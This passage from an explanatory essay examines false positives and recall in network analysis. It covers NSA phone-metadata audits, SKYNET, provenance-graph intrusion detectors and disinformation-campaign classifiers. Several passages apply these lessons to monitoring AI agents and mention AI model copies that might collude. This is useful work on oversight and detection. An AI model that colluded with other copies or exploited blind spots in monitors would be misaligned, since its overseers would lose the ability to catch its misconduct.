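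Borgatti, Carley and Krackhardt measured this sensitivity in *On the robustness of centrality measures under conditions of imperfect data* (2006). They added or deleted people or links at random in random networks and checked how accurate the measures remained. Accuracy fell smoothly as errors increased, and the different measures responded in much the same way. As a rough guide, if 5 per cent of the data is missing, about three names on a list of the ten most central people will be wrong. At 10 per cent, only a little over half the list is right, and at 25 per cent most of it is wrong. A wrong name is someone who isn't among the ten most central people, and that person may be guilty or innocent.

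Because the decline was regular, they suggested that researchers could put confidence intervals around the scores, at least for random networks with random errors. Police records don't qualify if Sparrow is right that their gaps aren't random. A police force might be missing a random 10 per cent of all calls, or every call made by the members who are careful about phones. In the second case, the most careful members would always appear unimportant, and an interval based on random errors would be misleading.

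### Breaking up a group that investigators already know

Network analysis is more promising when investigators have already identified a group and want to disrupt it. Sparrow advised police to look for people who are both central and hard to replace. Krebs noted that the pilots among the hijackers fit this description, because many of the links ran through them and the plot needed their skills.

Booker (2012), in *The effects of observation errors on the attack vulnerability of complex networks*, simulated this kind of operation with a faulty map of the network. Each test started with an artificial network, usually of 100 people with 5 per cent of the possible links. Booker put errors into a copy of it, used the copy to choose the people with the highest betweenness, and removed those people from the original. The operation did well if the largest group still connected was small.

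With a correct map, removing the most central people worked much better than removing people at random, though usually only once the operation removed at least a tenth of the network. The advantage disappeared when enough links were wrong or missing. Leaving people off the map did the most harm, because an operation can't remove someone who isn't on it. When enough people were left off, choosing targets by betweenness did worse than choosing at random from a complete map.

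Adding people who did not belong to the network made little difference to the results. But Booker counted the removal of such a person only as wasted effort, so an operation could arrest innocent people and still score well. The artificial networks also stayed the same during an operation, whereas real members who know they are being watched can change their links.

The hunt for Saddam Hussein was a real success. *Dark Networks* (2004), a blog post that quotes the Washington Post, reports that Major General Raymond Odierno, whose forces captured Saddam, had realised months earlier that the key was to work out Saddam's family and clan support around Tikrit. The soldiers knew from the start whom they were looking for, which fits the Tangram guide's view that these methods worked when officials already knew a member of the group. They could also be certain when they had found him, whereas an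 analyst who lists the likely members of an unknown cell may never learn which names were wrong.

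## What audits of counterterrorism programmes found

Inspectors general and oversight bodies have checked what came of the leads from several programmes that traced links through phone and email records. They mostly asked whether a programme was useful, but a lead that didn't help investigators may still have been correct.

Suppose the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, starts from Adam in the pizzeria example and sends the FBI three phone numbers. Only Emil's number is a false positive, because he has nothing to do with the cell. Dina's is a true lead, but it is useless if she threw the phone away months ago and nobody can trace her through it. Bella's is true and useful, but redundant if the FBI already has it from Adam's phone bill. A redundant lead is an argument against collecting everyone's phone records, but not against following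 links, since the FBI also found Bella by following a link.

### Stellar Wind

On 4 October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised an NSA programme code-named Stellar Wind. The NSA intercepted the content of international phone calls and emails and collected metadata, the records of who contacted whom and when. It did this without court orders until the government moved the programme under the supervision of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in stages between 2004 and 2007.

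The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) describes the leads in detail. It remained secret until the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) gave the New York Times a censored copy. The copy was part of a joint report by the inspectors general of five agencies, who had conducted about 200 interviews.

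NSA analysts traced the contacts of phone numbers and email addresses they suspected terrorists of using. Most of the tips they sent to the FBI concerned numbers or addresses that were at best one or two steps away from a suspected one. FBI staff based at the NSA turned the tips into leads for field offices, but left out most of the detail to keep the programme secret. An agent in Detroit would typically not learn what connected the foreign number to terrorism, or how often the two numbers in the lead had been in contact. About half of the leads sent to Detroit and Seattle required the office to act, although the NSA had apparently given its top rating to only 5 per cent of its metadata tips.

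From October 2003, agents handled such leads by conducting threat assessments. They searched government and commercial databases for the phone number, asked state and local agencies to do the same, and sometimes interviewed the subscriber without explaining how the FBI had got the number. None of the agents the inspector general interviewed could recall opening an investigation as a result. Agents often closed the lead after finding no link to terrorism. One FBI manager said that field offices gave the NSA little feedback other than "You're sending us garbage."

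Some interviews in Seattle showed how accurate intelligence could produce a false lead. The people calling from abroad were often relatives of the person in Seattle. They had no phone at home, so they used a prepaid service at a local shop. A terrorist may well have used the same foreign number, but so did others, and the NSA could not tell from its records who had made a call. Like Carl's pizzeria, the shop's phone linked people who had nothing else in common.

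### What the FBI counted

In January 2006, soon after the New York Times revealed part of the programme, about 30 FBI analysts spent a week checking a random sample of the tips. These were phone numbers and email addresses that the NSA had sent between the start of the programme and the end of 2005. The government has blacked out the sample's size. The analysts called a tip significant if it led the FBI to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected terrorist, or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. A tip that only led an office to open an investigation didn't count. By this definition, 1.2 per cent of the sampled tips were significant.

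This figure is not the programme's precision, partly because the analysts counted tips with no known result as not significant. FBI headquarters had filtered out 28 per cent of the sampled tips without sending them to a field office, and offices had reported no result for another 22 per cent. Among the tips with a known result, about 2.4 per cent were significant. The definition also excludes true leads that achieved little, so the share of tips that pointed to someone really involved in terrorism may have been higher. But deporting a suspected terrorist would have counted as a success even if the person was innocent. Some significant tips were also partly redundant. In one case, the field office already had the information and was investigating the person, although it still described the tip as very beneficial.

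Even 1.2 per cent could be much better than chance. If one person in 10,000 is a terrorist, a list with 1.2 per cent terrorists has 120 times as many as a random list of the same length. Taipale would call this an excellent lift. But to benefit from it, agents in the field offices had to deal with about 59 other tips from headquarters for every significant one.

The FBI also checked every email tip that the NSA had sent between August 2004 and January 2006, and found none significant. Many of the resulting investigations were still open, so a few tips may have proved valuable later.

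Neither study covered the intercepted content of calls and emails. The FBI's general counsel, Valerie Caproni, looked for tips from this content that had contributed to investigations and found only a couple. Field offices considered the content tips less useful than the phone metadata, partly because the FBI was already monitoring many of the same targets with court approval. This suggests that many of the tips were redundant rather than false.

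### The cost of a false lead

The FBI probably followed up most false leads with only a few database searches and an awkward conversation, but it took some much further. In one case, a tip led a field office to upgrade a preliminary investigation of a person to a full one. The FBI obtained emergency permission for electronic surveillance, demanded records from companies and interviewed the person several times, but found nothing linking them to terrorism.

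Another error began with the seed, a phone number the FBI had found for someone it mistook for another person. FBI staff at the NSA asked for contact chaining on the number and interception of its calls, and the NSA began intercepting the same day. The chaining found no contact with any number linked to terrorism, and physical surveillance later confirmed the mistake. Unlike in the New York University tests, the wrong seed in this case did not spread suspicion to other people.

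Agents often thought that a tip was too weak to justify an investigation, but they needed an open investigation before they could demand a subscriber's name from a phone company. From 2003, FBI headquarters made these demands instead, issuing more than 500 of them from an administrative file, which was against FBI policy. The inspector general found no evidence that officials had deliberately tried to evade the rules, and thought they could have met the requirements by opening a proper investigation of al-Qaeda, although this would not have made any individual tip stronger.

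The FBI also usually kept the results of a threat assessment in its databases, even when the agent found no link to terrorism. These results could include a person's employer, foreign travel and family members. The inspector general concluded that the FBI had assessed many people for whom it found no such link, but gave no total, and recommended that the Justice Department start tracking the assessments and their results. After more than seven years, outsiders still lacked that total, the number they would most need to work out a false-positive rate. The CIA, which also received reports from the programme, had not systematically assessed their value either.

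### How officials defended the programme

Robert Mueller, the FBI's director, told the inspector general that a low percentage of hits was no reason to dismiss a programme. His policy after 11 September was to follow every lead, and he noted that calls from the public also produced thousands of leads that led to nothing. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said that the FBI had treated the leads as certain when they were only "narrow threads" that could help it build its knowledge.

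Both arguments have some force. An agency might reasonably make 59 unsuccessful checks to find one terrorist if each check is quick and harmless. But if the tips were only threads, as Hayden argued, the FBI had little reason to require action on so many of them, especially without telling agents how strong each one was. One supervisor complained that he had no way to decide which leads mattered most, and another said that very few would have been a priority if they had come from an ordinary source.

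The inspector general examined five investigations that officials often cited as successes. In some, a tip had led the FBI to take useful action. The NSA had recommended another as an example, but the FBI's Counterterrorism Division said the NSA's reporting had played no part in it. The inspector general concluded that the programme had value in some cases but generally played a limited role.

### Three hops through the phone records

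From May 2006, the NSA collected the phone metadata part of Stellar Wind under a court order based on Section 215 of the Patriot Act. It received the records of most Americans' calls every day and kept them for five years. Analysts could search the full database only from a seed number approved by one of 22 officials. The official had to have a reasonable suspicion, supported by reasons the official could state, that the number was linked to a terrorist organisation. Analysts could then follow the number's contacts for up to three hops.

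The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) gives an example of how quickly contacts multiply with each hop from a seed number. If everyone has 75 contacts and none of them overlap, the first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second reaches 5,625 (75²), and the third reaches over 420,000 (75³). Even if 20 of the numbers at the third hop belonged to terrorists, they would be only about one in 21,000.

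In reality, friends have friends in common, which makes the total smaller, but a single busy number can make it much larger. If Carl's pizzeria is one hop from the seed and has 1,000 customers, those customers alone could add 75,000 numbers at the third hop.

The NSA used about 300 seeds in 2012. From that year the court also allowed it to copy the results of all approved searches into a separate database, the "corporate store". PCLOB calculated that the store would contain records involving more than 120 million phone numbers. Analysts could search it without a suspicious seed and use methods other than contact chaining. Senator's argument that people connected to a known suspect are more dangerous than average matters much less when so many people are connected to one. If the store covered 120 million of about 315 million Americans, the people in it could be at most 2.6 times as likely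 as average to be terrorists, even if it included every terrorist in the country.

NSA analysts passed on as leads only a small fraction of the phone numbers and similar identifiers within three hops of a seed. Between May 2006 and May 2009, the NSA sent other agencies 277 reports containing about 2,900 of them, or roughly ten per report. The searches affected the privacy of everyone whose records analysts could see, but a check for false positives should look at the identifiers the NSA reported.

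### Twelve success stories

After Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed the programme in 2013, the intelligence agencies listed 54 cases in which it or another surveillance programme had contributed to a success. Twelve involved the phone records. PCLOB had access to classified material on these cases, and asked in each whether investigators could have got the same result without bulk collection. It sorted them as follows, with some cases in more than one row:

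| What the phone records did | Cases |
|---|---:|
| Added or confirmed details about known suspects or plots | 7 |
| Indicated that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 |
| Helped investigators set priorities in an urgent case | 4 |
| Helped to identify an unknown suspect | 1 |
| Revealed that a known suspect had entered the United States | 0 |
| Directly contributed to discovering a plot | 0 |
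| Directly contributed to disrupting an attack | 0 |

The details the phone records added were nearly always redundant. In 2009, Najibullah Zazi planned to bomb the New York subway. The NSA discovered him by intercepting emails he sent to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan, not by searching phone records. The records later supplied a previously unknown phone number for one of his accomplices, Adis Medunjanin, but the FBI already knew about Medunjanin's connection to the plot. The lead was correct, so it would count as a success in a study of precision, but PCLOB saw no sign that the FBI had needed bulk collection to get it.

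The only unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, who lived in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect connection between his phone number and a Somali number that it associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin several years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case after the NSA's finding, and in 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of sending money to al-Shabaab.

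PCLOB thought that agents might have found Moalin even without this lead, because the number was already linked to open FBI investigations. *NSA Bulk Phone Data Collection Unlawful, Appeals Court Rules* (Setzer, 2020) reports that federal judges later found the collection illegal but upheld the convictions. In *United States v. Moalin*, the judges explained that the government had not needed the phone metadata to justify its wiretap. They added that any public statements by officials that suggested otherwise were inconsistent with the classified record.

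Defenders of the programme also argued that it could have found Khalid al-Mihdhar before the attacks of 11 September. In early 2000 he phoned an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA listened to the calls but didn't know where he was calling from. PCLOB replied that the NSA already knew the safe house's number and could have traced him without collecting the whole country's records, by asking American phone companies for any calls to or from that number.

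PCLOB accepted that bulk collection had advantages. A search took almost no time, went back five years and covered several phone companies at once. Ordinary requests could take days and usually returned only direct contacts. But in the cases it examined, the board found no concrete result that had depended on these advantages.

### When a search finds nothing

In five of the twelve successes, the search found no US contacts. Hayden had similarly argued that Stellar Wind helped to show that fewer terrorists were living in America than officials had feared.

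This is a legitimate use of link analysis, and it creates no false suspects. But its value depends on recall, the share of real contacts that the search detects, and neither audit measured this. Suppose one foreign plot in ten involves somebody in the United States. If a search with 50 per cent recall finds nothing, the chance that the plot has a US contact falls only from 10 per cent to about 5 per cent. With 90 per cent recall, it would fall to about 1 per cent.

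Attacks that came close to succeeding provide a little evidence on recall. PCLOB noted that the programme gave no warning of Zazi's plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, or the attempted car bombing in Times Square. Some officials compared the programme to fire insurance, which is worth having even if there has never been a fire, but the comparison is less convincing because the programme missed these three plots.

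PCLOB recommended ending the programme, although two of its five members disagreed. Its audit is good evidence that investigators rarely learned anything both new and important from the phone records, especially since the government had chosen the cases. But it is not evidence that most of the 2,900 numbers belonged to innocent people, because a programme with perfect precision can still be nearly useless if it only finds suspects whom the police already know.

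### The successor programme

Congress ended the bulk programme in 2015 with the USA Freedom Act. Phone companies then kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two hops of an approved seed. If each number has 75 contacts, as PCLOB assumed, the two-hop limit reduces the reach of one seed from more than 420,000 numbers to 5,700. In 2017, the government had 40 targets and still received more than 500 million call records, including duplicates, according to ODNI's annual statistics.

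According to PCLOB's 2020 report, the NSA spent over $100 million on this programme and produced 15 intelligence reports, at nearly $7 million each. Thirteen gave the FBI only information that it already had or obtained in other ways. The other two contained unique information. The FBI used one to check a person, but took no further action, and used the other to open an investigation.

These numbers are too small to estimate precision reliably, and an intelligence report isn't the same as a flagged person. But they are consistent with the earlier audit's finding that redundancy was the main weakness. The narrower programme did not solve this problem, because it still started from suspects whom the FBI was often investigating by other means.

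The NSA deleted its collection of these domestic phone records in 2018, after finding that it had received some it had no right to, and stopped using the programme in early 2019. The legal authority for it expired in March 2020. Agencies can still carry out contact chaining on records they obtain lawfully by other means. Independent auditing in the United States has become weaker since January 2025, when President Donald Trump removed three members of PCLOB, which left the board without a quorum.

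### Starting from the terrorists instead of the tips

In *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (2014), Peter Bergen and colleagues at New America, a Washington think tank, examined what had started the investigations of 225 people. The US authorities had linked them all to al-Qaeda or similar groups and had charged them with terrorism since 11 September 2001, except for some who died before they could be charged. Bulk phone records had played an identifiable part in starting at most four of the investigations (1.8 per cent). Most had started through traditional methods, such as informants and reports from the public or from relatives.

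The study comes closer to measuring recall than precision, but it measures recall incompletely. Like reconstructions from court records, it omits terrorists who were never caught. It also cannot show whether a programme might have found a person soon afterwards if an informant had not identified them first.

Bergen and colleagues also relied on public records, and in more than a quarter of the cases they could not tell from these what had started the investigation. Some of those investigations could have begun with a secret NSA tip. But PCLOB had access to classified files and reached a similar conclusion about the phone records, so secrecy probably doesn't explain the low figure.

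### A more favourable verdict in Britain

In 2016, the British government asked David Anderson, its independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to assess four powers in a bill before Parliament. The powers allowed the intelligence agencies to intercept communications in bulk, acquire communications data such as phone records in bulk, hack into equipment in bulk, and keep large sets of personal data.

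Anderson (2016), in *Report of the Bulk Powers Review*, concluded that the operational case was proven for every power except bulk hacking, for which it was distinct but not yet proven. He and a security-cleared team examined about 60 case studies and internal documents, and questioned some 85 intelligence officials. Like PCLOB, they asked whether other methods could have achieved the same results, and found that the alternatives were often slower, less effective, more dangerous or more intrusive.

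In a press release, the UK Government quoted Anderson's finding that in one case, a kidnapping in Afghanistan, one or more of the hostages would very probably have died before a rescue attempt if bulk interception had not been used. It also quoted his view that bulk acquisition of communications data was crucial in counter-terrorism and other fields, and that targeted requests could not match it.

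This last conclusion conflicts directly with PCLOB's, since bulk acquisition is the closest British equivalent of the Section 215 programme. This may be partly because the British agencies used their powers for many more purposes, including espionage, cyber-defence, organised crime and child sexual abuse, which gave searches more chances to succeed. Results from powers used abroad also might not be redundant, because British agencies can't rely on a phone company in Afghanistan to cooperate, whereas the FBI can demand records from one in San Diego.

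The two reviews also applied different standards. PCLOB looked for cases where phone records had made a concrete difference to the outcome, and weighed any unique value against the effect on privacy. Anderson emphasised in a web post (Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, *Bulk Powers Review*, 2016) that he had considered only the operational case for the powers. He left Parliament to decide whether they were proportionate. A reader can therefore accept that the powers work and still think they affect too many innocent people.

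The civil liberties group Liberty (2016) cautiously welcomed the decision to hold the review, and noted that Anderson submitted his report two months after the government published his terms of reference. A more serious limitation for estimating errors is that the agencies selected the case studies. An agency could supply 60 genuine successes whether it had followed 100 leads or 100,000. Anderson's review is therefore strong evidence that bulk data can be useful, but it is almost no help in estimating the false-positive rate.

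### SKYNET and the journalist

The auditors published no false-positive rate for any of these programmes. The NSA did calculate one for SKYNET, an experimental system for finding al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. The NSA's slides about SKYNET, which The Intercept published in 2015, come from the system's developers, not auditors, but they include the two error rates that the audits lack.

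SKYNET combined travel patterns, phone habits and contacts into a score for each of about 55 million phones. Its developers had only seven known couriers. They trained the system on six of them and tested whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 random phones, whose users they assumed were innocent. When they set the threshold to miss half of the couriers, the false-positive rate was 0.18 per cent. After they added other phone numbers from intelligence reports to the training data, the rate fell to 0.008 per cent.

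Even these low rates would produce many false positives among 55 million phones. Suppose that 100 of the phones belonged to couriers. At a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent, the system would find 50 of them and wrongly flag about 99,000 other phones, so only 0.05 per cent of the flagged phones would belong to couriers. At a rate of 0.008 per cent, it would find the same 50 and wrongly flag about 4,400 others, which would raise that share to about 1 per cent. The system would be useful for shortening a list for further checks, but far too imprecise for deciding who is a terrorist.

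The miss rate is also very uncertain. If a system finds four of seven couriers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its recall runs from about 18 to 90 per cent. The seven couriers the NSA had identified also may not behave like those it hadn't.

One of the highest-scoring people was Ahmad Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden, and his job involved travelling to meet militants and the people who could arrange interviews with them. In phone records alone, this work looks very much like a courier's. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. If he was telling the truth, the developers presented a false positive as evidence that their system worked. The same could happen in any test that relies on an agency's own list of suspects.

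Accounts differ on how the NSA used the scores. In Ars Technica in 2016, Christian Grothoff and J. M. Porup argued that SKYNET might have contributed to the deaths of thousands of innocent people in drone strikes. Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that the slides described a way to find leads for analysts and did not show a high score leading to a strike. Zaidan later sued the US government, claiming that it had put him on a kill list. In 2018 a federal judge dismissed his claim because the fact that SKYNET had flagged him was not enough to show that he was on such a list.

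## Graph detection in computer networks and on social platforms

SKYNET's developers had only seven known couriers to learn from. Companies that defend computer networks or run social platforms have many more cases, and they can create new ones by hiring people to attack their own systems. They also control their machines, so they can log almost everything that happens on them. In these respects, their data resembles AI agents' logs more than phone records do.

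### One false alarm in 100,000

Rare attacks cause the same problem for computer security as rare terrorists do for intelligence agencies. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, estimated how low an intrusion detector's false-positive rate has to be. He imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, and counted every ten records as one event. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so two of the day's 100,000 events are intrusions.

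If the detector catches both intrusions but wrongly flags one innocent event in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day and two-thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day and only 2 per cent of its alarms are real. The office has a single security officer, who probably has other duties. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most stop trusting a system when half its alarms are false. He concluded that the false-positive rate had to be below 1 in 100,000.

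Several of the detectors that researchers had tested by then had false-positive rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than this target, especially those that flag unusual behaviour. The best detectors of known attacks came close to the target, but that test used simulated traffic, and the tested detectors' recall fell sharply when the attacks were new.

As Axelsson acknowledged, the estimate depends on what counts as an event. Suppose a detector judges every record separately, with the same false-positive rate, and flags all 20 records from the two intrusions. It will also flag about ten innocent records, so about 67 per cent of the flagged records belong to real intrusions. But the officer may have to investigate each innocent record as a separate incident. That makes about 12 incidents, of which two, or 17 per cent, are real.

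Attacks can be rare among a large organisation's logins. King and Huang (2022) tested a detector on 58 days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory, in which 750 logins were part of an attack, or about 13 a day. A large organisation could easily record ten million logins a day. At that volume, even a detector that met Axelsson's target and caught all 13 attack logins would raise 100 false alarms a day, so its precision would be about 11 per cent.

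Their detector learns which users and computers normally connect to each other and flags connections that seem unlikely. It did better than earlier methods on the Los Alamos data and better still on a second data set, OpTC. In OpTC, however, they labelled every connection to or from a compromised computer as malicious for the rest of the day. If a colleague opened a shared folder on that computer an hour after the attack, flagging the colleague would count as a correct detection.

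### How a computer's records become a graph

A provenance graph shows what happened on one or more computers. Its nodes are running programs (processes), files and network addresses, and its links are events, such as one program starting another or writing to a file. *NODLINK* (Li, Dong et al., 2023) gives the example of an attacker who takes over a web browser and uses it to start PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands. PowerShell then runs a program that steals passwords, which the attacker uses to get into a second computer. Only about 200 of the more than 20,000 events in the graph belong to the attack. System administrators also use PowerShell for ordinary maintenance, so flagging every use of it would not help.

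Some detectors look for patterns written by experts or learned by a program from past attacks. *CLIProv* (2025) compares two attacks, one through a web server and one through the Firefox browser. Both attackers opened a connection for sending commands, downloaded a program, gained higher privileges and ran the program. A detector that has this sequence as a pattern can find it in another setting, but CLIProv can't detect attacks that differ significantly from its patterns.

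Patterns can also be too broad. One rule in the detector HOLMES flags any program that runs commands after contact with an untrusted internet address. A web server is contacted by such addresses all day, so after the first contact the rule flags every command the server starts.

Other detectors learn what normal activity looks like and flag whatever differs from it. Li and colleagues' NodLink first scores each process by how unusual its name, commands and files are. It then finds a small set of links that connects the unusual processes, and raises an alarm if the connected group has an unusually high score. As in Jensen and colleagues' second pass, the links help because processes that look unusual by chance are usually scattered, whereas the steps of an attack are connected.

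### Counting attacks and counting nodes

Li and colleagues tested NodLink on more than 300 computers belonging to ten customers of a security company, including schools, factories and healthcare providers. NodLink learned from three days of activity and then searched the next two. To find out what had happened, the company's staff checked about 135,700 alerts from an ordinary detector with over 1,000 rules. About 2,000 of the alerts (1.5 per cent) were true, and these came from seven attacks.

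NodLink found all seven attacks, and 35 per cent of the graphs it reported contained one. This is a large improvement on the 1.5 per cent for ordinary alerts, although each of those concerns a single event rather than a graph. The true recall may be lower, since the seven would not include any attack that the ordinary detector had missed. In five earlier tests on public and laboratory data, NodLink raised only one false alarm in total.

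Precision is very different if we count the nodes inside each reported graph. The table compares NodLink with an earlier detector, UNICORN, on the customers' computers and on CADETS, a public data set from a DARPA exercise in which a team attacked a computer.

| Detector | Data | Precision by whole graph | Precision by node |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| UNICORN | CADETS | 100% | 0.01% |
| NodLink | CADETS | 100% | 14% |
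| UNICORN | Customers' computers | 15% | 0.04% |
| NodLink | Customers' computers | 35% | 14% |

On CADETS, every graph that UNICORN reported contained an attack, but only about one node in 8,000 was related to it. For one of the attacks on the customers, UNICORN reported a graph of more than 100,000 nodes and NodLink reported one of about 260. Each graph counts as one correct alarm, just as a list of 100,000 people would if it included a terrorist cell.

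Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap when they tested DefendCLI, a detector that concentrates on the commands that programs run. In three simulated attacks on cloud computers, its precision by node was 8, 38 and 18 per cent, against 4, 19 and 5 per cent for NodLink. When the researchers counted detected attack techniques instead, both systems had perfect precision and recall in all three attacks. Someone who read only the results by technique would think that the problem was solved and that the two detectors were equally good.

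Wu and colleagues had also run an older detector on logs from a Microsoft security centre and asked analysts to check the results. Only 0.07 per cent of the alerts gave the analysts something they could act on. Wu and colleagues note that the other alerts were not necessarily false, so this figure, like the one for the NSA's leads, isn't the precision.

The best unit for measuring precision depends on what happens after an alarm. If a company responds by disconnecting a computer, it mainly needs to know whether there is an attack on that computer. If the company deletes every file in the reported graph, or an agency investigates every person in such a graph, precision by node matters more. Developers of a monitor for AI agents could likewise count messages, agents or whole tasks, and could get a very different precision for each.

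Recall also depends on the unit counted. Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Should We Need to Go*, planted an attack with 44 malicious nodes on a Windows test computer. A detector called Orthrus found one of them, on average, and flagged about three innocent nodes. Its recall by node was 2 per cent, but one correct node may be enough for an analyst to discover the attack and trace the rest of it, as in a seeded search. *ORTHRUS* (2025) describes this design, in which the system flags a few nodes and then follows their links to reconstruct the attack.

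Another detector, Kairos, found 42 of the 44 malicious nodes but also flagged 2,821 innocent ones, so its precision was 1.5 per cent. Orthrus would give an analyst four nodes to check and Kairos nearly 3,000, a difference that their AUCs of 0.97 and 0.94 didn't reflect.

### Credit for being close

Some researchers also give detectors credit for alarms near an attack. Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026), in *Where the Numbers Come From*, re-examined the results of the detector ThreaTrace on CADETS. ThreaTrace had flagged 994 nodes, and seven of them were on its developers' list of malicious nodes. That is a precision of 0.7 per cent, but the developers' scoring method gives 93.8 per cent for the same alarms.

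The method counts a malicious node as found if there is an alarm within two hops of it, and ignores false alarms within two hops of a malicious node. These rules raised the count from seven correct alarms to 12,847 detections. Under the same rules, arresting Emil would count as finding Adam, because both phone Carl's pizzeria and are therefore two hops apart.

The result also depends on which nodes are counted as part of the attack. ThreaTrace's developers listed 12,852 malicious nodes in this data, or 3.6 per cent of the total, while Orthrus's developers listed 46, or 0.013 per cent. With the same alarms, a third detector, MAGIC, has a precision of 94.4 per cent by the first list and below 0.1 per cent by the second. Moon and colleagues don't judge which list is right. Sparrow had found it hard to decide who belongs to a crime family, and deciding which nodes belong to an attack is apparently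 no easier, even when the attackers were working for the people who ran the test.

Moon and colleagues inspected the code of nine detectors and found that the developers of four had used the test labels, which mark the attacks, to choose a model or threshold. An operator can't do this with an attack that hasn't happened yet. When they made the choice without the labels, a score that combines precision with the share of attacks found fell by 0.16 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1. The detectors still ranked in the same order, so the tests could be used to compare them but not to predict how well they would work.

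### Normal activity that keeps changing

Bilot, Jiang and colleagues (2025) re-implemented eight leading detectors of this kind in *Sometimes Simpler is Better* and concluded that the systems were not viable for practical use, although recent studies had reported nearly perfect results.

One reason is that real computers do new things all the time. Xiao and colleagues compared DARPA's data with logs from customers of a large technology company. In DARPA's data, over 96 per cent of processes had mostly familiar activity, with less than 20 per cent of their records unlike anything seen before. On a customer's computer, only about 65 per cent did, and for about a fifth of processes every record was unfamiliar. On computers whose activity changed often, three of the five detectors they tested had false-positive rates above 23 per cent when there was no attack at all. They found a way to reduce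 the rate from about 25 to about 10 per cent, which saves a lot of work but is still 10,000 times Axelsson's target. (He counted events rather than nodes, so the comparison is rough.)

A detector also can't simply learn normal behaviour on one computer and apply it to another. When Kairos was trained on a real user's computer, its AUC on the Windows test fell from 0.94 to 0.55, barely better than guessing. The user had downloaded files and connected to other computers, so the same actions by the attacker looked normal.

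Operators need a large amount of innocent data to set a detector's threshold. A common method is to flag any node that scores higher than every node in a period without attacks. If that period contains N nodes and behaviour doesn't change, the chance that a new innocent node scores higher than all of them is 1/(N + 1). An operator who wants a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 100,000 innocent nodes. When Moon and colleagues set one detector's threshold with only part of a day's data, its typical number of false alarms rose from 2 to 464.

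Links still help a great deal. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) reports a test on 41 million events that DARPA recorded over 11 days on one computer, which was attacked three times. A detector that flagged anything new for a given program or address found all three attacks but raised 51,000 false alarms a day. A detector that spread risk scores through the graph found all three within 140 seconds of their first events and raised 109 false alarms a day. That is more than 99 per cent fewer, but still far more than a security team could handle from a single computer. The second detector was a general one, and detectors built for provenance graphs might do better.

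### Accounts that post together

On social platforms, investigators look for groups of accounts that pretend to be independent but work for one organiser. These accounts may never contact each other on the platform, so investigators often link accounts that behave alike. They might link two accounts that post the same text, share the same web address or use the same hashtag within a minute of each other. A similarity network of this kind could also link two copies of an AI model that act alike without exchanging messages, whether or not they are colluding.

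Many of these links arise by chance. Suppose 1,000 people watching a two-hour television debate each use the same hashtag once, at random moments. About 8,300 of the 499,500 possible pairs will post within a minute of each other, although all they have in common is that they were watching the same programme.

In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020), Vargas, Emami and Traynor tested whether a classifier could distinguish disinformation campaigns from communities that coordinate openly. They used ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states or suspected of having state backing. For comparison, they collected tweets from members of the US Congress, members of the British Parliament, academic and professional security researchers, and randomly chosen users. This is a much harder test than comparing campaigns only with random users, because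 politicians also repeat each other's messages on purpose.

For each community, they built six networks a day, one for each kind of behaviour, such as retweeting another member or sharing the same link within a minute. They described each network by seven numbers, such as how many accounts and links it had, and trained the classifier on all 42 numbers. It classified a whole community's activity over a day or a week, not individual accounts.

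Given a week of activity at a time, the classifier had 98.5 per cent precision and 98.2 per cent recall on new activity from campaigns in its training data. On campaigns and communities that were not in the training data, recall was still 88 per cent, but precision fell to 60 per cent. About one case in three in that test was a campaign. When only one case in nine was a campaign and the classifier had fewer campaigns to train on, precision was 28 per cent.

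The 60 per cent result implies that the classifier flagged about 29 per cent of the ordinary cases. If one community in 1,000 were a campaign and the error rates stayed the same, about 0.3 per cent of the flagged communities would be campaigns. This estimate rests on only four ordinary communities, which Vargas and colleagues reused to get the ratios they wanted. Football supporters, churches and trade unions might resemble campaigns either more or less than Congress does.

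They examined the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook an ordinary community for a campaign. Three had an obvious explanation. Members of Congress were reacting to the State of the Union address and to the president's declaration of a national emergency, and members of Parliament were marking Remembrance Sunday. Krebs had suggested that a covert network might be easiest to discover during a burst of activity, but ordinary groups have such bursts too. The other seven days had relatively little coordinated activity and no event that could explain the mistake.

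The campaigns also differed. Accounts in a Saudi campaign posted identical tweets for most of 2018, then stopped and mainly shared the same links and hashtags. A Turkish campaign used a steady mix of methods. The classifier could learn the features of one campaign, but much of what it learned didn't help it recognise the next. Jonas and Harper make a similar argument about terrorist attacks, although here the classifier had millions of tweets to learn from.

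### How Tuenti found its fake accounts

Graph detection worked well at Tuenti, then the largest social network in Spain. Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues describe in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* how the company used a system called SybilRank to look for fake accounts, most of which sent spam.

Tuenti had mainly relied on users to report suspicious accounts. It received about 12,000 reports of abusive accounts a day and employed 14 people to check them, but only about 5 per cent of the accounts they inspected were fake. Automatic methods that looked at profiles and behaviour also performed poorly. Facebook's system had caught only 20 per cent of the fakes that researchers planted there, and users had reported almost all of the ones it caught.

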